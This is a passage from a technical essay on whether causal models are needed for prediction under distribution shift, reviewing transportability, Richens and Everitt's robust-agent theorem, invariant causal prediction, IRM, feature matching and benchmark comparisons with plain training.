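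A simulation with more variables shows the same problem. The outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten inputs are 1, but a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. A variable W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in the sources. Another variable, Z, copies the outcome 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms for W and the ten inputs may change between settings. A predictor that uses the inputs and W has an error below 5% in both sources but 49% in the simulated target. Using only the ten inputs, which are the direct causes of the outcome, gives an error of 20% everywhere. Using only Z gives an error between 3% and 5%. A consequence of the outcome can therefore predict it better than its causes do, if the mechanism that produces the consequence is stable.

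Causal Robust Optimization correctly chose Z, and the paper gives Z's worst-case error as 5%. But a target setting could have an odd number of 1s in every case and a W that records the hidden factor perfectly. W would then always differ from the outcome, and Z would be wrong 10% of the time. The 5% limit is therefore incorrect, although the ranking of the predictors is unchanged.

The method also requires a diagram, which is hard to draw for text or images because individual words and pixels are not natural causal variables. The coloured digits are an exception because the researchers coloured the images themselves and knew exactly how the colour could change.

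### Adapting with a little target data

A few target outcomes can partly replace knowledge of the diagram, because they can test assumptions that source data can't. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three inputs, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each a digit from 0 to 9. In the source, the outcome is X₁ − X₂, wrapped around to stay between 0 and 9, with random noise added 9% of the time. In the target, it is X₃ − X₂, with the same noise. A search for a set of inputs with the same relation to the outcome in both settings would find none. But someone who knows that both settings use the same subtraction can learn it from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂, without any target outcomes.

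Without this knowledge, the learner can fit one predictor for each way of matching source inputs to target inputs, along with predictors that use only target data. This makes at most 98 candidates, and the learner picks the one that does best on held-out target cases. Choosing among 98 predictors takes far less data than learning a table of outcomes for a thousand combinations of digits.

The method extends to outcomes that take several steps to compute. Suppose the target's outcome is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which no source mechanism computes. If the source includes mechanisms for the maximum, the minimum and the remainder after division, the learner can chain them together in the order of Euclid's algorithm. When the graphs and the matching mechanisms are known, the bound on the extra error has two parts. The part for mechanisms that also occur in the source shrinks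 in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of source cases. The part for new mechanisms shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the usually much smaller number of target cases. A learner that also has to discover the graphs and the matches pays an additional cost of order

√( T³ · log T / n ),

where T is the number of variables in the target, including the intermediate steps. Short computations are therefore much easier to adapt to than long ones. For numbers up to 100, finding the greatest common divisor takes about 300 steps with repeated subtraction but only 21 with remainders. By this formula, the shorter version needs less than a five-thousandth as much target data for the same additional cost.

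The simulations needed much less data than the bound suggests. With ten variables, and ignoring constant factors, the bound on the additional loss falls below 0.1 only after about 230,000 target cases. In the simulations, the learner nearly matched one that knew the true structure after about 5 target cases when those cases included the intermediate steps, and after about 15 in a similar task without intermediate steps. If the target's last step was a multiplication that never occurred in the source, the learner did no better or worse than one that used only target data.

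For the greatest common divisor of two digits, about 20 target cases were enough. A learner that used only target data was still behind after 1,000 target cases, assigning the correct answer about 12% less probability on a typical case. Pooling all the source and target data did even worse, with about half the probability, because it mixed different operations. These results come from artificial problems with steps that could be reused exactly. The theory also assumes no hidden common causes and that every combination of values sometimes occurs, and real data often violate both assumptions.

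In the May 2025 version of the paper, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim wrote that generalizing to an unseen target is "not possible without asserting a causal structure". In their example, the outcome in the sources is a fair coin toss regardless of the input, while in the target it matches the input 90% of the time. Like the two-target argument, this example shows only that something has to link source and target. The link need not be causal, since a small divergence and a small joint error are also enough. A later version makes a weaker claim, which the example supports, that generalization requires "stable structure" connecting the two distributions.

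## Whether a full causal model is necessary

A partly known causal model can be enough to predict outcomes in one new setting. The case for needing a complete one is strongest when the same predictor has to handle every possible change to its environment. Richens and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, we could reconstruct the causal model by observing how such a predictor responds to each change. This result is the best support for Manning and Horton's claim that only a fully specified causal model could guarantee accurate predictions, but it supports a narrower claim than theirs.

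### Decisions, shifts and regret

The theorem is about agents, meaning anything that chooses a decision after seeing some inputs. A utility U measures how good the result is. It depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of which the agent may not see. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is a guess at an outcome and a smaller error gives a higher utility. A policy is a rule for choosing decisions, and its regret is the amount of expected utility it loses compared with the best policy:

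δ = E[U, best policy] − E[U, agent's policy].

A causal graph with its probabilities, also called a causal Bayesian network, describes the environment. A new setting is the same environment after an intervention. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. A local intervention could set every room's temperature to 20 degrees, raise it by two degrees, or swap the values of a yes-or-no variable. Local interventions are possible whatever the graph is, so the theorem does not assume the knowledge it is meant to derive. Other changes make sense only for some graphs. For instance, nobody can make sleep depend on exercise if exercise already depends on sleep, because the arrows would form a loop. The theorem also covers mixtures, which apply each of several local interventions with some probability.

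Theorem 1 is about agents without regret, which choose the best policy after every mixture of local interventions. If such an agent knows which intervention has taken place, then for almost all environments its policies determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects utility, directly or indirectly.

Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ after each intervention, and the policies then determine an approximate network. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may lack the arrows for weak effects. Theorem 3 is the converse mentioned earlier, that a good enough network yields good decisions after any known change.

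### How decisions reveal the model

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases, X and Y. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can change them. Suppose the painkiller's net benefit is as follows.

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | −2 | 3 |
| With X | −1 | 4 |

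We know these numbers and want to find out how X and Y are related, but we can only watch the doctor, who always makes the best decision for a group.

Take a ward where a treatment has removed X from every patient, and let p be the share who have Y. The painkiller's average benefit is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2. The doctor withholds it, which tells us only that p is at most 0.4. To find the exact value, we mix in patients who have both diseases, for whom the benefit is 4. The doctor can't tell the patients apart and has to treat them all alike. If a share q of the mixed group comes from the ward, the average benefit is

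q(5p − 2) + 4(1 − q).

As we raise q from 0 to 1, the doctor at first gives the painkiller and then stops. If the doctor stops at q = 0.8, the average benefit must be zero there. So 5p − 2 = −1, and p = 0.2.

Now take a ward where everyone has X, and let r be the share who have Y. The average benefit is 4r − (1 − r), or 5r − 1. This time the doctor gives the painkiller, so we mix in patients with neither disease, for whom the benefit is −2. If the doctor switches when half the group comes from each ward, then 5r − 1 = 2, and r = 0.6. Giving people X raises the rate of Y from 20% to 60%, so X causes Y. If Y caused X instead, p and r would be equal, and changing Y would change how many people have X.

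In larger networks, the proof starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works backwards through their causes. If we hold every variable but one fixed, the remaining one depends only on its direct causes. Each switch in the agent's decision then gives an equation with one unknown probability.

Regret makes the switching point less exact. If the doctor may lose up to 0.2 in expected benefit, the switch in the first ward could come anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.84. Our estimate of p would be between about 0.15 and 0.25. We could miss an effect of a few percentage points, but not a jump from 20% to 60%.

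Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which could affect the other. They simulated an imperfect agent by letting it choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the allowed regret. Even when this limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow. The procedure therefore tolerates a good deal of error in very small environments. Because the agents were simulated, the experiment doesn't show whether a trained system could achieve low regret after so many different shifts.

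### What the theorem implies for learning from data

Low-regret predictors for every local shift together determine the causal model, so an algorithm can learn them all only from data that also determine the model. But labelled source data often fit several models. In the earlier example, the data on exercise and sleep are the same whether exercise affects sleep or sleep affects exercise. No algorithm can therefore use those data alone to find the best predictor after every change to either variable, even if it knows which change occurred.

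Unlabelled inputs from the target setting can help show which variables affect others. For example, if we know that an intervention directly changed only people's sleep, and the share of people who exercise also changes, then sleep must affect exercise.

This argument doesn't follow from the causal hierarchy theorem or from transportability theory. The hierarchy theorem shows that observations leave at least one question about interventions unanswered, but an agent might make good decisions without answering it. Transportability theory assumes that the researcher's knowledge takes the form of a causal graph, so it can't show that other kinds of knowledge would be inadequate. Richens and Everitt make no assumption about how the agent arrives at its policies.

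### The conditions behind the theorem

The theorem requires success after every mixture of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including those the agent never observes. We learn much less from a single shift. When the doctor withholds the painkiller from patients without X, we learn only that at most 40% of them have Y. A doctor who worked only on that ward would need to know nothing more. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer shifts to reveal a less complete model.

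The agent also has to know which intervention took place. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its task easier, so an agent that has to detect the shift itself needs at least the same knowledge. But the harder task may be impossible. If the inputs cause the outcome, reversing every outcome is a local intervention that leaves the inputs unchanged. By the two-target argument, an agent that sees only the inputs can't do well both with and without the reversal, even if it has a perfect causal model of the source.

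A critic on the Alignment Forum calls this assumption unnatural, since real agents have to find out about changes through their senses (*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*). *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to infer which domain it is in from its own experience. Suppose two buildings contain identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that reliably gets out of both must reach the junction with different memories in each building. If it always reaches the junction, and its expected loss is a tenth of the loss from a wrong turn, the total variation distance between its memories in the two buildings is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

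This agent only has to distinguish domains that call for different actions. Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions about the agent's memory to recover how each domain works. The agent also gathers data in the target domain, so the result doesn't cover predictions about a setting from which there is no data.

The original theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment variables that determine utility. This holds for most predictions, but not for a robot's movements or for medical predictions that change how doctors treat the patient. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

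The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which means that the exceptions have probability zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. In one exception, X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and expected utility depends only on the average. Changing X then never changes the best decision, so we can't infer X's effect on Y from the agent's decisions. The theorem also excludes tasks in which one policy is best whatever the environment's probabilities are. For example, a machine that sorts balls by colour and can detect each ball's colour needs no causal model of how the balls got their colours.

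Even when all the conditions hold, the agent "learns" a causal model only in the sense that someone who knows the utility and the list of variables could work out the model from the agent's decisions. The Alignment Forum critic finds the term "world model" misleading because the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model internally. An agent that used a long table of the best decision after each intervention would count as having learned a causal model. A researcher can therefore build a predictor that meets the theorem's standard without first writing down a causal model.

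### New goals in the same environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in an environment that doesn't change. A world model here gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. They require the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

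Suppose we want to know how often a robot succeeds when it tries to pick up a part. We can let it choose between two goals, succeeding at most k times in a series of attempts or succeeding more than k times. The value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how likely each attempt is to succeed. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

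If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and about 0.011 for goals of up to 5,001 steps. There is no such limit for an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action, because its choices can show which action is most likely to work but not how likely that action is to work.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance and allows agents to choose partly at random. He adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

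Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. Suppose an agent can predict tomorrow's exercise and sleep from today's. That may be all it needs to pursue any goal, regardless of whether exercise affects sleep on the same day or sleep affects exercise. But if someone changed the mechanism for one of them, the agent would need to know which one affects the other. So an AI system that performs well on a wide range of tasks may still lack the causal knowledge it needs to adapt to a changed environment.

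### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how well an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new setting when its causal model is unknown. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever its model predicts will be best, and that the model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the original setting.

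In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Among its original patients, 40% have normal blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half of them. The problem is to predict which treatment the system will prefer for new patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them normal blood pressure.

For the 40% whose blood pressure would have been normal anyway, the second drug changes nothing. This group contributes 40 percentage points to treatment B's success rate and 20 to treatment A's. For the other 60%, the data don't show what the system expects each treatment to do once their blood pressure is normal. It could expect a treatment to work for all of them or for none. The possible success rates are therefore:

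- Treatment B: between 40% and 100%.
- Treatment A: between 20% and 80%.

Treatment B's expected advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so we can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove that each limit is exact, meaning that some internal model consistent with the data reaches it.

The same calculation can give a definite answer when the unknown group is smaller. If 80% of patients already had normal blood pressure, treatment B's success rate would be at least 80% and treatment A's at most 60%. The system would then choose treatment B, and we could predict this without a causal graph or any knowledge of its internal model.

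But we would have to know what the second drug does. Bellot and colleagues also show that if the system learns only that some mechanism has changed, not how, we can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. Data on the inputs in the new setting can narrow the possibilities, though not always enough to exclude a decision. The same problem could arise with human players in a new game if they act on beliefs that their earlier play didn't reveal.

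### Whether a full model is enough

Manning and Horton base their claim about causal models on the premises that a correct and fully specified model would guarantee accurate predictions and that nothing else would.

A full causal model of the source is enough only if we also have an exact account of what changed. If any change is possible, that account may already contain what we wanted to predict. For example, if disease Y arises in a different way at a new hospital, a full account of the difference would include the new probabilities of Y. If every mechanism differs, the account is a complete model of the target, and the source model adds nothing.

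A source model is more useful when most mechanisms stay the same, because only the changed ones need relearning. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh et al., 2020) finds that a causal model adapts much faster than a non-causal one when the intervention is on the cause. But relearning usually requires data from the target setting, including outcome data if the mechanism that produces the outcome has changed.

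A full causal model guarantees correct probabilities and the lowest possible error in the target setting, but that error may still be high. For example, when an organizer decides who exercises and sleep doesn't depend on exercise, the correct model gives each person a 50% chance of sleeping well, so every predictor is wrong half the time.

In another respect, the premise is too strong. The model doesn't have to be exactly right, because Theorem 3 shows that a network with small errors leads to only a small loss. Manning and Horton themselves think full causal models are rarely feasible in complex social settings, because building them generally takes strong assumptions that researchers often can't verify. They call the full model a theoretical ideal and recommend testing prompts on several related games instead.

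### Whether anything less would do

The premise that only a full model would work is false for many particular targets. The table lists four guarantees that require less.

| Guarantee without target outcomes | What it relies on | Targets it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A TDS learner accepts and certifies a predictor | One rule in the class is right in both domains | Those that need a different rule |
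| Importance weighting gives the target error | Covariate shift and overlapping inputs | Those with a different chance of each outcome given the input, or with new inputs |
| A transport formula gives the recovery rate in another city | The mechanisms without an S node are the same | Those where one of these mechanisms differs |
| A doctor makes the best decision after one known shift | At most 40% of the patients have Y after that shift | Those where more than 40% have Y |

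None of these guarantees requires the functions behind a causal graph, and only the transport formula requires the graph itself.

None of the four guarantees covers every target, so a defender of the claim could object that they fall short of the "arbitrary new environments" in Manning and Horton's introduction. This is a good objection to statistical procedures, but it applies to causal models too. If someone reverses all the outcomes without telling us, a complete causal model of the source gives the wrong predictions. A fair comparison would give both sides some knowledge of the target. The statistician should be allowed to know that the outcome rule did not change if the causal modeller is allowed to know exactly what did.

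Richens and Everitt's theorem makes this comparison fairly, since every agent has the same information about the shift and can use any method. But the causal model it shows to be necessary is a network of probabilities, which is less than a fully specified model. Nayebi proves a similar limit for agents that act over many steps. Even perfect performance on the diagnostic goals generally reveals only the effects of actions, not what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. Working that out requires a fully specified model, which an agent doesn't need in order to perform well.

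### Whether covariate shift is a causal assumption

The defender might also argue that the statistical guarantees implicitly assume causal models. Covariate shift is the most plausible example. If the inputs cause the outcome, no hidden factor affects both, and only the mechanism that generates the inputs changes, then the chance of each outcome given the input stays the same, as covariate shift assumes. People who assume covariate shift often have such a causal model in mind.

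But covariate shift can also hold when the outcome causes the input. Suppose sleep affects exercise, and 80% of people who exercise sleep well. If a researcher recruits a second group by choosing more people who exercise, 80% of the exercisers in that group will still sleep well, because the choice depended only on exercise. Covariate shift therefore holds. If an organizer instead makes randomly chosen people exercise, the figure falls to 50%, so covariate shift fails even though the causal direction is the same.

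Covariate shift is therefore a statement about probabilities that several different causal stories could make true. One could still call it causal in a broad sense, since justifying it usually involves some knowledge of how the data came about. Richens and Everitt note that researchers can represent biased selection by adding a variable to a causal graph. But by that broad definition, nearly any justified assumption about a new setting would count as causal. Covariate shift would also still be far less than a fully specified causal model, because it doesn't specify which way the arrows point, what the hidden factors are, or how the inputs arise.

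### What remains of the claim

A weaker version of the claim holds for arbitrary new environments. Suppose an agent does nearly as well as possible after every mixture of local interventions, and knows each time which intervention took place. Its decisions then determine an approximately correct causal network of everything that affects its success, except in special environments. If an agent's training data and other knowledge don't determine such a network, the agent can't be guaranteed to do this well.

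"Arbitrary" here covers only changes to a fixed set of variables, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the move from a dictator game to a public goods game, which adds new variables.

For a single given target, the requirement is even weaker. A researcher has to know enough to rule out the possible targets that fit the available data but on which the predictor would do badly. That knowledge may be causal, such as a list of mechanisms that stay the same, or it may be a limit on λ or on how sharply outcomes change with the inputs. To trust the fairness prompt in the public goods game, for example, a researcher would need a good reason to believe that the prompt still describes people's choices when contributing costs them nothing, but would not need to know how people would play every possible game.

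## Stable predictors learned from several domains

The prompt about numbers between 6 and 9 fits the $20 dictator game but not the $5 game, so adding a second game was enough to rule it out. Several machine learning methods use the same idea. They train on two or more source domains and keep only the relations between inputs and outcome that hold in all of them, in the hope that these will also hold in the target.

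*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this hope with photos of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose, though, that 80% of the cow photos from one country have a green background, compared with 90% from another. The link between cows and green then varies by country, unlike the shape of a cow. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, so this difference between countries is lost.

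### Why direct causes stay reliable

Suppose we want to predict the level of a river from the rainfall upstream and the number of calls to a flood hotline. Rain raises the river, and a high river makes people call. If we measure each variable as a difference from its usual value, in suitable units, then

level = rain + noise,

calls = level + noise,

where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1.

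Predicting that the level equals the rain gives an average squared error of 1. A change in the weather or in the hotline does not affect the first equation, so the error stays at 1. Predicting the average of rain and calls initially gives a lower error, 0.5. But if an advertising campaign adds 10 calls, every prediction increases by 5 units, and the average squared error rises to 25.5. Larger campaigns could increase the error without limit.

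*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states the general principle that, if no hidden factor affects both the outcome and its causes, the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes stays the same after any intervention on other variables. The distribution may change if it is conditioned on only some of the direct causes, or on indirect causes instead. For example, if rain affected the river's level only through a tributary, the relation between rain and level would no longer hold after engineers diverted the tributary.

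The principle also fails if the outcome's mechanism changes. Suppose a new dam halves the effect of rain on the level. If rain has a variance of 4, the squared error of the rain rule doubles from 1 to 2, and we could not have foreseen this from data on rivers without dams. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude arbitrary changes to this mechanism, since they would make prediction impossible, and allow only the amount of noise in the outcome to change.

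### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several domains can help us find which inputs are the direct causes. Invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues, fits a linear regression on every subset of the inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the error variance are the same in every domain.

Suppose we have data from two valleys that differ only in the variance of rain, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With plenty of data, we get the following results.

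| Inputs used | Coefficients, first valley | Coefficients, second valley | Squared error, first valley | Squared error, second valley | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Calls | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | No |
| Rain and calls | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The method selects only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes the test, which here means rain. If the test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of direct causes passes with at least 95% probability. When that set passes, every selected input must belong to it. So with at least 95% probability, all the selected inputs are direct causes.

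This guarantee holds for any number of domains, but the method may select nothing. With a single domain, every subset passes, including the empty one, because there is no other domain to compare. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is enough to find all the direct causes: the domains include a separate intervention on each input, or there are just two domains and the noise in every input changes between them. The basic method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the outcome and its causes, and that nobody intervenes on the outcome.

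In real data, many subsets may pass. Peters and colleagues used 13 attributes of 4,739 American pupils to predict who would earn a university degree, treating pupils who lived near a college and those who lived farther away as two domains. Of the 8,192 possible subsets, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had clear effects. A partial list like this is a weak basis for prediction in a new domain, because the relation between an outcome and an incomplete set of its causes can change.

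The researchers also used the method to find which yeast genes affect which others. The two domains were 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They checked predicted effects using strains that lacked the supposed cause and that they had left out of the analysis. Of the eight predictions they could check, six (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% of random guesses. No alternative method got more than two of its top eight right. With a looser requirement for how well the model had to fit, 9 of 21 predictions were correct. These results show that the method can find causes, but they don't measure how accurately it predicts outcomes in a new domain.

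### Using unlabelled inputs from the target

The rule that averages rain and calls is stable in both valleys because the hotline works the same way in each. It would fail in a valley that advertises its hotline, so a rule that is stable across the sources may not be stable in the target. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) also uses unlabelled target data to work out which inputs are safe to use.

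In one example, the source data contain three blood measurements from untreated mice. The first measurement affects the second, which affects the third. The task is to predict the second in mice given a drug that directly changes the first and third. In the source data, the third is the better predictor of the second because their relation is less noisy, but the drug alters that relation. The first is a less accurate predictor, but its relation to the second stays the same under the drug.

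Magliacane and colleagues look for a separating set, which is a set of inputs such that, once we know them, also knowing whether a case came from the source or the target doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome. We can't test this directly without target outcomes, so the method infers it from other patterns in the data. Suppose the untreated mice differ in age, and age is related to the second measurement overall but not among mice with the same first measurement. This suggests that the first measurement affects the second and that no hidden factor affects both. With a similar check on the third measurement, an automated theorem prover can show that the first measurement is a separating set.

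The algorithm tests sets of inputs in order of how well they predict in the source, best first, and stops when it can prove that a set is separating. If it finds none, it abstains. It doesn't need a causal graph, and one labelled source domain can be enough if a variable such as age varies within it. But it assumes faithfulness and that the change of domain has no direct effect on the outcome. It also assumes that any independence involving the outcome in the source holds in the target too.

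In 200 simulated systems of three variables, with 1,000 cases per domain, the method gave an answer in 121. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the interventions. When the target was very similar to the source, it had no advantage and seemed to do worse. The researchers also made 1,000 small datasets from blood measurements of mice with different genes switched off. The method abstained on 170 of these and did about as well as ordinary feature selection on the rest. It could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

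### Invariant risk minimization

Choosing among inputs makes little sense for images, because no single pixel is a cause of the label. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, instead learns features from the inputs. Unlike domain-adversarial training, it doesn't try to match the features' distributions, but looks for features from which the same predictor is best in every source domain. Write Φ for the function that computes the features, w for the predictor that uses them, and R_e for the average error in domain e. The objective is to

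minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimize R_e(w∘Φ) in every source domain e.

This is hard to compute, because checking each candidate Φ means finding the best w in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore treat the output of Φ as the prediction itself, multiply it by a number w, and ask whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the error in any domain. The practical objective is

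Σ [ R_e(Φ) + c · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where c sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

If we pool equal amounts of data from the two valleys and predict the river level from calls alone, the best coefficient is about 0.78. A smaller coefficient would lower the error in the first valley, and a larger one would lower it in the second. The slope of the error is therefore not zero in either valley, so IRM penalizes this predictor. The penalty for using rain alone is zero.

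But the penalty for the average of rain and calls is also zero, and that predictor has a lower error, so IRM chooses it. An advertising campaign in the target domain would then make its predictions wrong. The two valleys differ only in their rainfall, and adding more valleys of this kind would not help, because IRM needs a source domain where the hotline works differently.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds a relation that holds in every allowed target if the source domains are numerous and varied enough. With d inputs and linear features of rank r (roughly, r independent features), the theorem requires at least

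d − r + d/r

source domains. For 100 inputs, that is 100 domains if r is 10 and 52 if r is 50. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is a linear function of some underlying stable variables plus independent noise, and that we can recover those variables linearly from the inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear features, though two or three domains were enough in their experiments.

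*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses these failures more generally. In a linear model with too few source domains, a predictor that relies on unstable features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower error than the stable predictor. With nonlinear features, a predictor can look almost perfectly stable in the sources and still behave like one trained without the constraint in targets that differ enough from them.

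The best-known test of IRM uses coloured digits like those described earlier. Colour matches the label for 80% of images in one source domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the target. In each domain, 25% of the labels are wrong.

| Method | Accuracy in the sources | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the pooled sources | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
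| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM comes close to the greyscale model without any instruction to ignore colour. But its success depends on c, which is usually chosen by comparing accuracy on held-out source data. Here the colour rule is about 17 percentage points more accurate on such data, so this procedure would favour a c near zero, which amounts to plain training.

### When feature matching is guaranteed to work

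Zhao and colleagues showed by example that giving features the same distribution in source and target can raise the target error. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, identify when matching features reliably helps. They study linear causal models where source and target differ only in the averages of some variables. Their version of feature matching picks the linear predictor with the lowest source error among those whose average prediction is the same in both domains.

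The table gives the squared error in the target for two examples with three inputs each.

| Predictor | Inputs cause the outcome | Outcome causes the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear predictor for the target | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Direct causes only | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Plain training on the source | 0.200 | 2.600 |
| Feature matching | 16.333 | 0.086 |

When the inputs cause the outcome, a shift in the inputs also shifts the outcome. In the example, the average outcome falls from 2 in the source to −2 in the target. Matching keeps the average prediction at 2, so the predictions are 4 units too high on average, which accounts for 16 of the 16.333. If the outcome causes the inputs instead, a shift in the inputs leaves the outcome unchanged, so the average prediction should stay the same, as matching requires.

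Chen and Bühlmann show that matching guarantees a low target error if the outcome causes the inputs and the outcome's distribution does not change. One labelled source domain and unlabelled target inputs are enough. The guarantee is for linear features, and other features can do much worse even in a favourable case. For instance, matching the averages of the inputs' absolute values gave an error of 0.667 in the second example.

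If the outcome's average changes as well, matching can be worse than plain training. Chen and Bühlmann propose a correction that needs at least two labelled source domains. It first finds a combination of inputs whose average, for any given outcome, is the same in every source domain. Because this combination responds only to the outcome, it can roughly substitute for the missing target outcomes. The method uses it to remove the effect of the changed outcome from the inputs, then matches what is left.

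If the inputs can shift in any way, using only the direct causes gives the lowest worst-case error. But a causal predictor can have a higher error than a method that also uses unlabelled target inputs, which help to show which shift took place. In their second example, none of the inputs is a cause of the outcome, so the causal predictor ignores them all and has more than twice the error of feature matching.

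### What the source domains have to cover

Even if we know the direct causes, the source domains may not include the values those causes take in the target, just as offers at a stake of $20 did not show what people would offer at $5. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 proof by Ahuja and colleagues that generalization is impossible even in a simple linear problem unless the source and target overlap in their causal features.

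Vuong and colleagues then ask what else a predictor needs to be as good as possible in every domain. In their model, each image depends on a causal factor, such as an animal's shape, and an environmental factor, such as the background. The label depends only on the causal factor. They assume unlimited data from each source domain and that the sources together include every value of the causal factor.

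Such a predictor must be as good as possible in each source domain, and its features must keep all the information in the image about the label's stable causes. For example, if horns and coat pattern both identify cows in the source domains, a network might learn only the coat pattern without losing accuracy in those domains. It would then fail in a country where cows have plain coats.

Being optimal in every source domain is enough for success if one of these conditions also holds:

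- The features contain the stable information about the label and do not change with the environmental factor.
- The sources include every combination of causal and environmental factors, such as each animal on each background.
- The predictor stays optimal after every transformation that preserves the causal information, such as replacing the background.

With only a few source domains, nobody can verify any of these conditions. Vuong and colleagues argue that existing methods aim for them in ways that discard useful information. For instance, forcing features to match across domains may remove the horns along with the background. Ensembles combine models trained from different starting points or on different parts of the data. One model may rely on horns and another on coat pattern, so an ensemble is more likely to keep both cues.

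### Comparisons with plain training

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a benchmark that evaluates all methods under the same tuning rules. They found that plain training on the pooled source data did about as well as methods designed for new domains. Earlier papers had often reported large gains, but from comparisons in which the methods were not all tuned the same way.

Later work has mostly confirmed this result. Vuong and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods based on feature matching, stable predictors or data augmentation still did not consistently beat plain training. Ensembles did, by a large margin, as did methods that average a network's parameters from different points in training. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (May 2026), Jalaldoust and Bareinboim again reported that existing methods bring no consistent improvement. In their results for coloured digits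 under DomainBed's rules, with the link between colour and label reversed in the target, plain training, IRM and four other methods all had an accuracy of around 10%. IRM's original advantage had disappeared, probably because source data alone gave no reason to choose a high value of c.

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest why ordinary training often works well. When people label images by looking at them, the image causes the label, and people in different domains mostly label the same image the same way. The relation between image and label is then stable without any special method, and the remaining difficulty is collecting enough varied images. Arjovsky and colleagues expect stable predictors to help more when the label isn't made by looking at the input, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

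Large pretrained models provide some of this variety. But a pretrained representation may encode both a digit's shape and its colour, and the predictor built on it can still rely on the colour. Pretraining makes the useful information more likely to be available, but does not ensure that the final predictor uses it.

### Causal features in real tables

In *Predictors from Causal Features Do Not Generalize Better to New Domains*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome. They compared models trained on only those features with models trained on all features, both in the original domain and in a new one.

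In all 16 tasks, models that used all features were more accurate in both domains than models that used only causal features. Using only causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy from the original domain to the new one. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features".

This is strong evidence against using causal features by default, but it does not contradict the theorems. The shifts may have been mild. In the river example, if advertising adds s calls, the squared error of the rule that uses rain and calls is 0.5 + s²/4. This exceeds the rain rule's error of 1 only when s is above about 1.4. For any smaller shift, dropping the calls increases the error. Magliacane and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern.

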